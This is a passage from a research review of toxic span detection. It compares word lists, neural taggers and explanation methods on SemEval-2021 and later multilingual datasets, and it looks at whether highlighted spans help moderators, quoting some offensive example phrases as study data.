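A word list's score depends heavily on how the team makes the list. One team used a look-up table of the words that raters had marked as toxic in the training posts and scored only 0.416. Such a table presumably contains many words that are harmless in most posts. Lists from outside the competition also did worse. A published list of 551 abusive words scored 0.331, and an extended version with 2,989 words scored 0.510. The list of 1,616 hate words in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* scored 0.332.

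Using the training spans thus improved a word list's score by 14 points over the extended published list. Replacing the list with the winning combination of language models added another 6. The best word list took little compute to run, but it depended on the same expensive annotation as the neural systems.

### The results side by side

| System | Character F1 |
|---|---|
| Winner: two taggers and a start-and-end model | 0.708 |
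| Runner-up: two taggers | 0.708 |
| Median team | 0.676 |
| Tagger without a pre-trained language model | 0.657 |
| Best word list, built from the training spans | 0.650 |
| Attention on a BERT classifier | 0.609 |
| SHAP on a BERT classifier | 0.599 |
| Best published word list | 0.510 |
| Marks nothing | 0.197 |
| Marks characters at random | 0.122 |

The tagger without a pre-trained language model was one of two simple baselines that came with the data. In tests by Chhablani and colleagues, the baselines scored 0.657 and 0.651, so a small network that learned only from the training posts was hardly better than the word list. Most of the advantage over the list came from pre-training, the general training that a model like BERT gets before fine-tuning.

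Making the pre-trained model larger didn't help, though. Zhu and colleagues found that size had no significant effect, and Chhablani and colleagues did about as well with the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Paraschiv and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa did worse than a basic BERT.

Scores from different teams depend on each team's skill as well as the quality of its method. Schouten and colleagues avoided this problem by running all three kinds of method on the test set themselves. Their BERT tagger scored 0.644, a word list built with Zhu and colleagues' procedure scored 0.598, and the best of four rationale methods scored 0.576. The methods ranked in the same order as in the competition, but the tagger's lead over the list was slightly smaller, at 4.6 points.

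### The word list's precision

The 119-word list had higher average precision than the winning system (0.767 to 0.750) but lower average recall (0.822 to 0.897). Taken at face value, this means a moderator could trust the list's highlights slightly more than the winner's.

However, these figures probably overstate how well the list performed. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 0.751 for the published list of 551 words, but an F1 of only 0.331. Schouten and colleagues tested what appears to be the same list on the same posts and found a similar recall and F1, but a precision of 0.447. The most likely explanation is that Zhu and colleagues' average does not penalise a system for toxic posts in which it marks nothing. A short word list marks nothing in many posts, so it would benefit from this more than a neural system.

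Part of the difference may come from how the programs matched words. Schouten and colleagues' program also found listed words inside harmless ones, such as "lame" in "blame". But that would have lowered their F1 as well, and their F1 was slightly higher. In their own comparison, the list built from the training spans had a precision of 0.595, against 0.647 for the BERT tagger. So the competition result is weak evidence that word lists are more precise than taggers.

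### Posts without a gold span

About a fifth of the test posts have no gold span, so any mark on them scores 0. The system papers allow a rough split of the scores:

| Gold spans in the post | Share of test posts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.22 (runner-up), 0.25 (Paraschiv and colleagues) |
| One | 70% | about 0.81 (winners' taggers, estimated) |
| More than one | 10% | 0.77 (winners' taggers) |

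Zhu and colleagues published a combined score of 0.685 for posts with no span or one span. The estimate of 0.81 assumes that their taggers, like the other two systems, marked nothing in about a quarter of the posts with no span.

Nguyen and colleagues' system marked a span in 308 of the 394 posts that had no gold span. It lost 15.4 points on those 308 posts, more than half of the 29 points by which it fell short of a perfect score. On the posts with a gold span, its average works out at 0.83, compared with 0.76 for Paraschiv and colleagues' system. It ranked higher entirely because of these posts, since it did slightly worse on the posts without one.

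*UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* reports that its attention method's score rose from about 0.6 to 0.808 when the researchers gave it the correct whole-post labels instead of the classifier's predictions. For this method, too, deciding whether to mark anything in a post was a bigger problem than choosing which words to mark.

The organisers' report states that the winners' start-and-end model was slightly better than the taggers on posts with a single span. But the published scores (0.691 against 0.685) include posts with no annotated span, so the small lead may only mean that the start-and-end model left more posts unmarked. On posts with several spans, the taggers were clearly better (0.771 to 0.737), as one would expect, since they don't have to match starts with ends.

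### Long spans and function words

Ghosh and Kumar counted 1,650 single-word spans among the 1,850 in the test set. Their count and the errors that Nguyen and colleagues list show that the runner-up's success depended heavily on span length.

| Length of gold span | Number in test set | Runner-up marked every word |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 1,650 | 87% |
| Two words | 136 | 28% |
| Three or more words | 64 | 6% |

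The attention method in *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* also found single-word spans more often than longer ones (78% versus 16%).

Many of the long spans in the table were partly found. For the gold span "Bunch of cowards", the runner-up marked only "cowards", which still gives a character F1 of 0.61. For "burn them at the stake" it marked "burn them", but for "big, fat, orange buffoon" it marked nothing.

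Long spans are difficult partly because there are few training examples and partly because their words can be harmless on their own. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, designed their system with such expressions in mind. They used the output of several DistilBERT layers instead of only the last. This improved their score, and they came fourteenth with 0.685.

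Systems often left out function words, such as "of" in "piece of crap", but this error had little effect on their scores. A system that marks "piece" and "crap" without "of" or the spaces still scores 0.82 on that phrase. Even if all 200 multi-word spans lost that much, the overall score would fall by less than two points. Paraschiv and colleagues found that their models tended to make the opposite mistake, adding neighbouring words to a toxic expression.

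### Mistakes in the gold answers

Nguyen and colleagues' system marked words in 308 posts where the gold answer marks none. They thought that raters had overlooked toxic words in many of these posts, one of which begins "I wish this moron would have been shot to death". They had an obvious interest in blaming the labels, but leaving posts like this one unmarked is hard to defend.

The training data have similar problems. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) shows four training posts. In one of them, "You're just silly", the gold span is "silly", but another that calls people "silver spoon parasites" has no gold span. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* quotes another post in which the gold span is the meaningless fragment "r one th", while "liars" and "thugs" are unmarked.

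Chhablani and colleagues list what 36 of their systems and combinations marked in one long test post, which ends by calling its target "so dumb and ignorant". The gold span is "dumb" alone. Twenty-four marked "ignorant", ten marked nothing, and only two matched the gold span exactly. A system that marked both words scored 0.5. It's debatable whether "ignorant" is toxic, but the systems had learned from other posts that raters usually thought so.

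Schouten and colleagues examined errors on this test set by systems that had learned from other data or used published word lists. They considered the gold answer doubtful in 23.5% of these errors, which gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem.

### How much of the task was word recognition?

A system that marks nothing scores 0.197, and the 119-word list covered 89% of the distance from there to the winning score. By that measure, the competition mostly rewarded recognising common insults. The span lengths support this interpretation, since 89% of the spans in the test set were single words.

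Ghosh and Kumar reached a similar conclusion about their own system. It scored 0.689 on single-word spans that contained one of the 25 most common swear words or insults, and 0.174 on the other spans. They don't explain how they scored some of a post's spans separately from the rest, so the exact gap is uncertain. They concede that "a simple dictionary search" can find such words, and that a language model should be able to do more.

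The counterargument is that an average over all posts doesn't show where a language model is useful. A moderator hardly needs help to spot "idiot" in a short comment. The winner's lead of 5.85 points over the list is equivalent to getting 117 more of the 2,000 posts completely right. If those are the difficult posts, the lead is more useful to moderators than the average suggests.

Language models can use context, which a word list can't. Ghosh and Kumar's system marked "black" in a post where the word was part of an insult and left it unmarked in one where it was harmless, while a list has to treat both the same way. A list also can't mark all of "burn them at the stake" without marking "them" and "the" wherever they appear in other posts.

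But two posts containing "black" are only anecdotal evidence, and the runner-up completely marked just 42 of the 200 multi-word spans. No team published the word list's score separately for the difficult posts, so we can't tell how much of the winner's lead came from those posts. The language models probably helped most where context mattered, but they still failed on most of the spans that a word list would miss.

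## What is a highlighted span good for?

The organisers of the toxic spans competition hoped that highlighted spans would speed up moderators' work and explain a detector's decisions, but the competition tested neither use. No moderators took part, and the raters who marked the gold spans never saw a detector's output. The score, character F1, measures only how closely a system's spans match the raters'.

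### Plausibility and faithfulness

Researchers call a highlight *plausible* if it makes sense to people, which they usually test by comparing it with the words people would mark themselves. A highlight is *faithful* if it shows what the classifier relied on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that an explanation can be plausible even if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer.

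The usual tests of faithfulness remove words from the post and run the classifier again. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, use two such measures, which they took from an earlier benchmark:

- **Comprehensiveness** is the classifier's probability for its verdict on the full post, minus its probability after someone deletes the highlighted words. A high value means that the words mattered.
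- **Sufficiency** is the probability for the full post, minus the probability when the classifier sees only the highlighted words. Here a low value is good, because it means that those words were enough for the verdict.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented post "My gay neighbour is an idiot" a 0.90 probability of being toxic. Most people would mark "idiot" as the toxic part. But classifiers can learn to associate the names of often-attacked groups with toxicity, and this one has learned to do so with "gay".

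| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| "gay" | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The plausible highlight is "idiot", but the faithful one is "gay", because that is the word the classifier reacted to. A system that marked "idiot" would get a character F1 of 1, and the moderator would not learn of the classifier's mistake.

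This problem is inherent in the two-step design that the organisers recommended, because the tagger has no information about why the detector flagged the post. The tagger's marks may describe the post well, but they match the detector's reasons only by coincidence.

An implausible highlight can even be more useful than a plausible one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP to a toxicity classifier and looked at harmless comments that the classifier had flagged. SHAP sometimes highlighted a single swear word or piece of political jargon that wasn't toxic in context. If the classifier did rely on that term, the highlight shows a moderator the mistake and gives them good reason to overrule the classifier, though the paper counts such highlights as a weakness of SHAP.

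The deletion tests also have weaknesses. As with the word-deletion method of finding toxic words, a second insult in the post can hide the effect of removing the first. Deletion also produces broken sentences unlike the training data, and some neural networks react to these erratically. The tests also favor LIME, which finds its highlights by deleting words. Finally, different versions of the same test can give different results. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compared measures for hate speech detectors and found a correlation of only 0.41 between comprehensiveness and a "soft" version of it.

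### HateXplain: do accurate classifiers explain well?

Mathew and colleagues presented HateXplain at AAAI in 2021 as the first hate speech dataset with human rationales. They collected 9,055 posts from Twitter and 11,093 from Gab by searching for words on existing lists. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and named the groups it targeted. Their agreement on the labels was 0.46 by Krippendorff's alpha, and in 919 cases all three chose different labels.

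If the majority called a post hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. The researchers tried to give this job to the workers who had labelled the post, but couldn't always do so. Some of the "rationales" were therefore highlighted by someone justifying a label that other people had chosen.

HateXplain's workers highlighted about 5.5 words per post, out of an average of 23, far more than in the toxic spans data, where most spans are single words. The two kinds of highlight have little in common in practice. In a follow-up to the competition, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) marked every word in their posts that workers had highlighted anywhere in HateXplain. This scored a character F1 of 0.106, hardly better than random marking at 0.073. The same method scored 0.410 with words from their own training spans. They attribute the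 gap to hate speech being a narrower category than toxicity. The longer highlights probably contributed too, since they must contain many ordinary words, and precision was only 0.071.

Mathew and colleagues trained several classifiers and extracted highlights from them using attention or LIME. They also trained versions on the human rationales, pushing the model's attention towards the words people had highlighted. The table gives a selection, with token F1 as the measure of plausibility.

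| Classifier | Highlights from | Macro-F1 | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with a recurrent layer | LIME | 0.606 | 0.385 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
| Recurrent network | attention | 0.614 | 0.369 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, trained on rationales | attention | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT | attention | 0.674 | 0.497 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
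| BERT, trained on rationales | attention | 0.687 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, trained on rationales | LIME | 0.687 | 0.452 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

Mathew and colleagues conclude that models that classify very well cannot always give plausible and faithful rationales. The results for the best classifier, BERT trained on rationales, support this. Its highlights matched the human ones less well than those of a much weaker recurrent network, and its attention had the worst sufficiency of all the models.

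But the same BERT model had the best comprehensiveness when LIME supplied the highlights, and ordinary BERT beat the ordinary recurrent network on macro-F1, token F1 and comprehensiveness. These results don't show a trade-off between accuracy and explanation. The safer conclusion is that you can't judge a classifier's highlights by its accuracy, and that how well they score depends on the extraction method and the measure.

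The recurrent network shows that plausibility can improve without faithfulness. Training on rationales raised the token F1 of its attention from 0.369 to 0.506, but comprehensiveness stayed at 0.28. When LIME supplied the highlights, token F1 rose by only two points. The training seems to have changed which words received attention much more than which words the prediction depended on.

Marked spans can also improve a classifier, even if nobody sees the highlights. BERT trained on the rationales was better at telling toxic posts from normal ones when both mentioned the same group. A combined score over ten groups rose from 0.762 to 0.807.

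However, some of the rationales support doubtful labels. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 test posts where their model disagreed with the HateXplain labels, and found the label problematic in 335. They didn't review the posts where the model and labels agreed, so 335 out of 597 isn't the dataset's error rate.

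Pavlopoulos and colleagues found a similar mismatch between classification and highlighting in their 2022 follow-up. BERT separated toxic from harmless posts better than an LSTM did (an AUC of 0.961 against 0.909), but its attention gave worse spans (a character F1 of 0.491 against 0.577). The extraction method may again be the reason, since they simply averaged the attention in BERT's last layer. The LSTM improved at both classification and highlighting when they trained it on 80,000 more posts. Its AUC rose to 0.942 and its span F1 rose slightly, to 0.588.

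### Checking civil rewrites of toxic posts

The follow-up also used toxic spans to evaluate programs that rewrite toxic posts as civil ones, a use not considered in the competition. A site can use such programs to suggest politer wording to the user. Researchers usually measure success as the share of rewrites that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also checked whether the program had changed every toxic span at least partly.

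They compared two programs built on the same language model. CAE-T5 was trained on separate collections of toxic and civil posts, and SED-T5 on 2,222 toxic posts paired with civil versions written by crowd workers. The results below cover posts with at least one gold span, except in the last row, which covers all the posts.

| | CAE-T5 | SED-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the rewrite | 92.5% | 63.7% |
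| Program changed every toxic span | 96.9% | 62.0% |
| Both | 92.0% | 54.7% |
| Similarity in meaning to the original | 34.5% | 82.1% |

For SED-T5, the first and third rows differ by nine percentage points. In those 9% of posts, the classifier labelled the rewrite non-toxic even though at least one toxic span was unchanged. The usual measure would have counted all of them as successes. In another 7%, SED-T5 changed every toxic span but the classifier still labelled the result toxic.

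The span check does not measure whether a rewritten post keeps its original meaning. CAE-T5 did better on it partly because it often invented new content, and a program that replaced every post with "Have a nice day" would score 100% in the first three rows.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also checked the crowd workers' own rewrites. Since nobody had marked toxic spans in these posts, they used their best tagger, which found at least one span in 1,354 of the 2,778 originals. In all but six of those posts, the workers had changed every span. In one of the six, "he's not that stupid" became "he's not stupid", which is arguably milder although the marked word is still there. The tagger also marked words in 93 of the rewrites, sometimes wrongly, as with "useless" in a comment that called some information "totally useless".

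The tagger found no toxic spans in the other half of the originals. The toxicity classifier still gave these posts an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.94 for the posts with a span. A span check can therefore confirm that a rewrite has removed the explicit insults, but it can't assess posts whose hostility is only implied.

### Experiments with moderators

According to *Human-Aligned Rationale Learning for Explainable Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), researchers rarely test how explanation methods affect moderation. The best test with professionals is by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They recruited 25 experienced moderators from Snapchat, each of whom judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings:

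1. The moderator saw only the post.
2. The moderator saw the post and a general description of the rule it was supposed to break.
3. The moderator saw the post with coloured spans, each with a tag such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison".

The researchers varied the order of the settings and used each block of posts in every setting. Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average. The tagged spans saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which comes to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. The general description saved no time. Accuracy didn't change in either case. Nine moderators were significantly faster with tagged spans, 13 showed no clear change and three were slower. The three slower moderators had all started with that setting, so they may still have been getting used to the posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred the tagged spans.

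This is good evidence that highlights can save some time, but it doesn't show that a toxic span detector would. The spans came from human annotators. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately attached wrong explanations to 10% of the posts and included another 10% that broke no rule. They left out the best existing model for producing such explanations because it had an F1 of only 53% and would have been wrong about half the time. No group saw spans without tags, so the moderators may have benefited mostly from the tags, which the toxic spans competition didn't ask for.

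An earlier experiment tested plain highlights, with less encouraging results. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited 480 crowd workers. Each read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed whether the share of people who had called each one toxic was under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. The correct answers came from 54 other workers per comment set. Some participants also saw a model's prediction, highlighted words, or both.

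| What participants saw | Correct | Guessed too low | Guessed too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.9 |

Highlights didn't make people more accurate. With highlights, people underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often, and both changes were statistically significant. Carton and colleagues suggest that participants concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic ones elsewhere. The one clear benefit was speed. Reading a prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, and highlights eliminated that delay.

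The keyword version, in the last row of the table, highlighted words that a simple model treated as toxic wherever they appeared, much like a word list. It worked about as well as the neural network's highlights, so the six-point lead that the winner of the span competition had over a word list might make no difference to a reader. The comparison was a weak test, though, because about half of the comments had few or no highlights in any version.

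Carton and colleagues also chose comments on which the model often failed, so it classified only 38% correctly, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. They wanted to see whether highlights would help people catch the model's mistakes, and found that they did not. Their participants were untrained, which may explain part of the difference from the Snapchat result.

Highlights also affect how people judge a comment. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, asked 80 people, 11 with experience as moderators, to keep or delete 100 Korean news comments. One group saw the original comments with the offensive words underlined. Another saw those words replaced with milder ones, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall". Many people who could see the original words said they looked for harsh expressions, while those who saw the milder wording more often weighed the comment as a whole.

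Accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (0.79 and 0.80), and the difference in recall (0.62 and 0.67) wasn't statistically significant. But the group with the milder wording took 26 minutes, compared with 18 for the other group. It rated the hateful comments as less severe, yet felt just as tired and unhappy afterwards. Every group had some kind of marking, so the experiment can't show whether underlining is better than no marking. It does show another use for spans, since a program has to know which words are offensive before it can soften them.

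Two other studies suggest that it helps to say what is wrong with a post as well as where. In *Hate Explained* (2025), 100 participants tried seven settings, and tags for the writer's intent made them significantly more accurate. *BiasX* (2023), with over 450 participants, found that short written explanations of the prejudice a post implies helped people recognise subtly toxic posts, which are the most likely to have no toxic span.

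### Uses that character F1 doesn't measure

Highlights can help writers as well as moderators. *RECAST* (Wright and Shaikh, 2021) describes a tool that highlights the words behind a toxicity score, suggests alternatives, and lets the writer see the score change. For this use, the highlights must be faithful to the classifier. If the tool highlighted "idiot" but "gay" had raised the score, the writer could remove the insult and still have the post blocked.

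| Use of the span | What needs measuring | Does character F1 measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Show which words most people would object to | Agreement with people | Yes |
| Explain why a detector flagged a post | Faithfulness | No |
| Tell writers what to change to pass a filter | Faithfulness | No |
| Make moderators faster or more accurate | Time and errors in an experiment | No |
| Check a civil rewrite | Agreement with people, and whether the meaning survives | Only the first |
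| Soften or hide offensive words | Mostly recall | Partly |

Even when the goal is agreement with people, character F1 can give two very different errors the same score. Suppose a post contains two six-letter insults. A system that marks only one of them scores 0.67, as does a system that marks both along with 12 harmless characters. A moderator can read the extra characters in a moment, but may overlook the unmarked insult. Pavlopoulos and colleagues themselves warn that missed spans are more likely than extra ones to mislead a moderator who is short of time, and the underestimates in Carton and colleagues' experiment suggest they are right.

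## How have span annotation and span detection changed since 2021?

The 2021 competition covered only English, and its gold spans showed which words were toxic but not whom they attacked. Researchers have since marked spans in other languages and linked insults to their targets. They have also begun to use large language models to find spans and to produce training data for smaller models.

### Vietnamese and Urdu

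*ViHOS* (Hoang, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first Vietnamese dataset with marked spans. It contains 5,528 social media comments that an earlier dataset had labelled hateful or offensive, and the same number of clean ones. Annotators marked metaphors, insinuations and rude pronouns as well as open insults. In one example, a comment says that "thằng ad" (the admin) talks like a child in kindergarten. The annotators marked "thằng", a disrespectful word for a man, and the whole phrase that compares him to a child. This broad definition may be why comments with several spans outnumber those with one (2,926 to 2,434). In the English test set, only 10% of posts had more than one span.

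The paper reports that the dataset has 26,467 spans, but its counts by span length add up to about 12,700. The lower number fits better with the reported average of about two spans per comment.

Six students practised on batches of 100 comments, and over four rounds their average kappa, calculated on characters, rose from 0.42 to 0.64. Two people who had written the guidelines then reached 0.72 on 600 comments, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 in the 2021 competition. The students split the remaining comments, with only one student marking each. Every student's share also contained 100 of the 600 comments as a check, and anyone who scored an F1 below 0.81 on these had to start again. That rule partly explains the final agreement (a kappa of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.86).

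The best model, a large XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.777. Without the added clean comments, no model scored above 0.687. Hoang and colleagues conclude that clean comments help the models. But if they removed the clean comments from the test set as well as the training set, the scoring may explain much of the difference. Under the 2021 rule for posts without a span, a system that marked nothing would score 0.52 on the full Vietnamese test set.

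*MUTEX* (Arshad, Saleem and Hussain, 2026) presents 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, newspapers and YouTube, 54% of them toxic. Annotators tagged every word and reached a kappa of 0.82. The best system, XLM-RoBERTa with a CRF, had an F1 of 0.60. The CRF eliminated impossible tag sequences, which had made up 8.3% of the predictions, but raised F1 by only about a point.

Urdu has some difficulties that English lacks. About 18% of the texts are in Latin letters. Urdu has no fixed spelling in Latin letters, so "tu bewakoof hai" (you are stupid) also appears as "tuu bewaqoof hai". The system scored two points lower on these texts, and 1.4 points lower on texts that mix Urdu and English.

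These losses are too small to explain why the system does so much worse than the annotators' agreement would suggest. XLM-RoBERTa may have been trained on too little Urdu, which made up less than 1% of its pre-training text. The system's score and the agreement figure may also measure different things. Arshad and colleagues call their score token-level, but the formula they give counts characters. They warn against comparing it with English results, and that warning also applies to the Vietnamese results.

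### Who is attacked, and with which words

A toxic span may not show whom the insult is aimed at. *Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Canadians are very friendly, but their politicians are shit." The table shows what different kinds of annotation record about this post.

| Annotation | Result | What a moderator learns |
|---|---|---|
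| Whole-post label (OLID scheme) | Offensive, targeted, group | The post insults some group |
| Toxic span | "shit" (characters 55 to 58) | Which word is the insult |
| Span with its target | "shit", aimed at "politicians" (characters 39 to 49), harmful | The insult is aimed at politicians, not at Canadians |

The last row follows the scheme of their dataset, TBO. Annotators record the target, the offensive words (called the *argument*) and whether those words harm the target. A post can have several of these triples. "Peter is an idiot and an asshole, and so is John" has four, because both insults apply to both men. If a swear word is aimed at nobody, annotators leave the target empty.

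OLID counts cheerful swearing as offensive, a weakness that the harmfulness label addresses. In the tweet "Master of None was so fucking good", the target is a television series and the swear word is harmless. Of the 8,020 triples in TBO, 2,517 are harmless. About 29% of its 4,673 tweets contain no harmful triple, although the models behind SOLID had rated all of them as probably offensive.

Seven annotators agreed well on a trial of 350 tweets, with a kappa of 0.81 for harmfulness and 0.78 for the target. The best system, adapted from a method for finding opinions in reviews, did much worse, with a token F1 of 0.44 for targets and 0.26 for arguments. Its F1 was 0.23 when the whole triple had to match exactly.

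The low score for arguments is surprising, since taggers in the 2021 competition had little trouble with swear words and insults. A BERT tagger modelled on those systems reached only 0.24 here, and Zampieri and colleagues don't explain why. By contrast, *Muted* (2023), which extracts both elements from a classifier's attention, found that the target on its own was the hardest to find on the same data. Some of its apparent errors are debatable. In a tweet saying "the rich white people don't give a fuck about you", it marked "the rich white people", while the gold answer has no target.

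### The Chinese data and the CCL 2025 competition

*STATE ToxiCN* (Bai et al., 2025) added a fourth element. For every post, annotators recorded the target, the argument, the type of group attacked and whether the remark is hateful. According to *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026), the dataset has 8,029 posts, about 64% of them toxic.

One of the posts says that people from Henan, a Chinese province, are very hardworking and best suited to sweeping streets. A word list would match nothing, because the post contains no insulting words and even starts with a compliment. Linking "Henan people" to the remark about sweeping streets makes the prejudice visible.

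The dataset became the basis of a competition at the 2025 China National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL). More than 300 teams registered and 100 submitted valid results, according to Lu, Bai and colleagues (2025) in *Overview of CCL25-Eval Task 10*. The competition was slightly larger than the 2021 one.

The ranking used the average of two scores. The hard score requires all four elements to match exactly, while the soft score accepts spans that are roughly right. In *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a hard score of 26.7 out of 100 and a soft score of 48.4, an average of 37.5. The gap suggests that their system often found roughly the right words but missed the exact boundaries. Such errors are more likely in Chinese because it has no spaces between words. In *Penetrating Linguistic Disguises*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) name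 flexible word boundaries and slang as the main obstacles to exact extraction on this dataset.

The methods had changed too. Instead of training a tagger, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to write out the answer. Fine-tuning alone gave an average score of 35.4, and their additions raised it by only about two points. In another *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10*, Wu, Zou and Li (2025) worked on the prompts, also fine-tuned language models, and then merged several of them into one.

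### TRuST and toxic sentences

In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) let annotators mark an entire sentence as the toxic span, whereas the 2021 raters could only tick a box in such cases.

TRuST combines posts from five earlier datasets, including the 2021 toxic spans, HateXplain, TBO and ToxiGen. The language model GPT-3 wrote ToxiGen's texts, which are about minorities. Students relabelled 11,498 of the posts for toxicity, targeted group and toxic spans. Fine-tuned models labelled the remaining 287,000 or so, which makes those labels less reliable.

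The annotators chose the group from a list of 24 options instead of marking words in the post. For the sentence about Canadians, they would probably choose "politics". The list makes it easy to count attacks on each group, but it doesn't show which words name the target. Attacks on a private individual count as having no target.

Of the relabelled posts, 5,506 have at least one toxic span. They contain 7,065 spans, but only 1,334 different ones. The median span is one word long, the mean is 1.91 words and the longest is 11. Yet in 33% of cases the annotators marked the whole sentence.

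The low mean span length is hard to reconcile with so many whole-sentence spans. A third of 5,506 posts is about 1,800, or a quarter of all the spans. If those sentences averaged only eight words and every other span was a single word, the mean would already be 2.8. So the length figures probably leave out the whole sentences. If so, TRuST contains two quite different kinds of annotation: mostly short, familiar insults, and statements that are toxic only as a whole. Many of these statements may come from ToxiGen, which focuses on implicit hate and supplied 40% of the test posts.

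The three of the original six students who were still available agreed on the spans with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55. This version of alpha gives partial credit when one annotator's span contains another's, so it can't be compared directly with the kappas from 2021. Atil and colleagues describe their agreement as higher than in previous work, but the earlier figure they quote for spans is also 0.55.

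### ToxiREX and the surrounding conversation

In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) showed annotators whole Reddit exchanges instead of single comments, in English, Arabic, Turkish, Spanish, German and Dutch. For each comment that might be toxic, annotators first wrote down its main toxic implication. They then marked the words for the person or group it targeted, anyone the target was compared with, and what the comment implied about them. The words for the target could come from an earlier comment.

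In one exchange, two users argue about Ukrainian refugees who joined a Pride parade in Warsaw, and one calls it "cultural imperialism". The agreed annotation marks this phrase as the span accusing Ukrainians of bad behaviour. Neither word is an insult, and the comment doesn't mention Ukrainians, so a reader needs the earlier messages to understand the accusation.

Three annotators per language labelled just under 3,000 test comments. Their average agreement (kappa) on whether a comment might be toxic was 0.42. Even when all three saw a toxic implication, their average agreement on whether the comment was about the target's situation, qualities or behaviour was only 0.24.

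Schouten and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements are legitimate differences of interpretation. The three English annotators reviewed 47 comments and discussed why their answers differed. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. This supports the argument, but only for an easier part of the data, because all three had already agreed that these comments contained a toxic implication. The annotators were also judging their own disagreements.

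The researchers used GPT-4o to select the exchanges likely to be toxic and to label 125,000 training comments. They also tested it, along with other systems, against the human annotations. Any toxic exchange that GPT-4o missed during selection is therefore absent from the test set, which may inflate its scores.

Even so, GPT-4o's spans overlapped little with the human ones. For the words that carry the implication, the intersection-over-union was between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the language, equivalent to an F1 of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. This may be partly because GPT-4o and the annotator identified different implications. The researchers don't report the overlap between two human annotators, so it isn't clear how much better a system could do.

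### How a language model marks a span

A language model answers in text, and a program then has to work out which characters it meant. There are several ways to ask for the answer:

- **Copy and mark.** The prompt for TRuST tells the model to repeat the post with double square brackets around the toxic parts and to change nothing else. If no particular words are to blame, the model should answer "all sentence".
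- **List the phrases.** The prompt in Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), *ToxiTrace*, asks for the harmful phrases on one line, as short as possible and without explanation, and gives three examples.
- **Fill in a form.** For ToxiREX, GPT-4o had to complete a fixed set of fields. The software blocks any output that would break the format.
- **Ask in stages.** The researchers behind *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* first asked ChatGPT whether a comment targeted anyone, then which characteristic it targeted, and only then which words were involved.

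With the first method, a program removes the brackets and counts the characters before them. In the sentence about Canadians, the opening brackets come after 55 characters, so the span starts at position 55. But if the model leaves out "very" when copying the sentence, everything after it moves five places to the left. The program would then mark positions 50 to 53 of the original, which contain a space and "are", so the character F1 would be 0 even though the model bracketed the right word. A program can prevent this by checking that the copy without its brackets is identical to the original.

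If the model returns a list of phrases, it doesn't have to count positions, because a program can search for each phrase in the post. The search fails if the model has corrected a spelling or changed a word. If a word occurs twice, the program also needs a rule for whether to mark one occurrence or both. Having the model fill in a form guarantees that the answer has the right fields, but not that the words in them appear in the post.

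### Prompted models against fine-tuned ones

TRuST has the most detailed comparison. Its fine-tuned model was SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained to fill in missing phrases instead of single words. The language models in the table were given instructions but no labelled examples, and all the test posts were toxic.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
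| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

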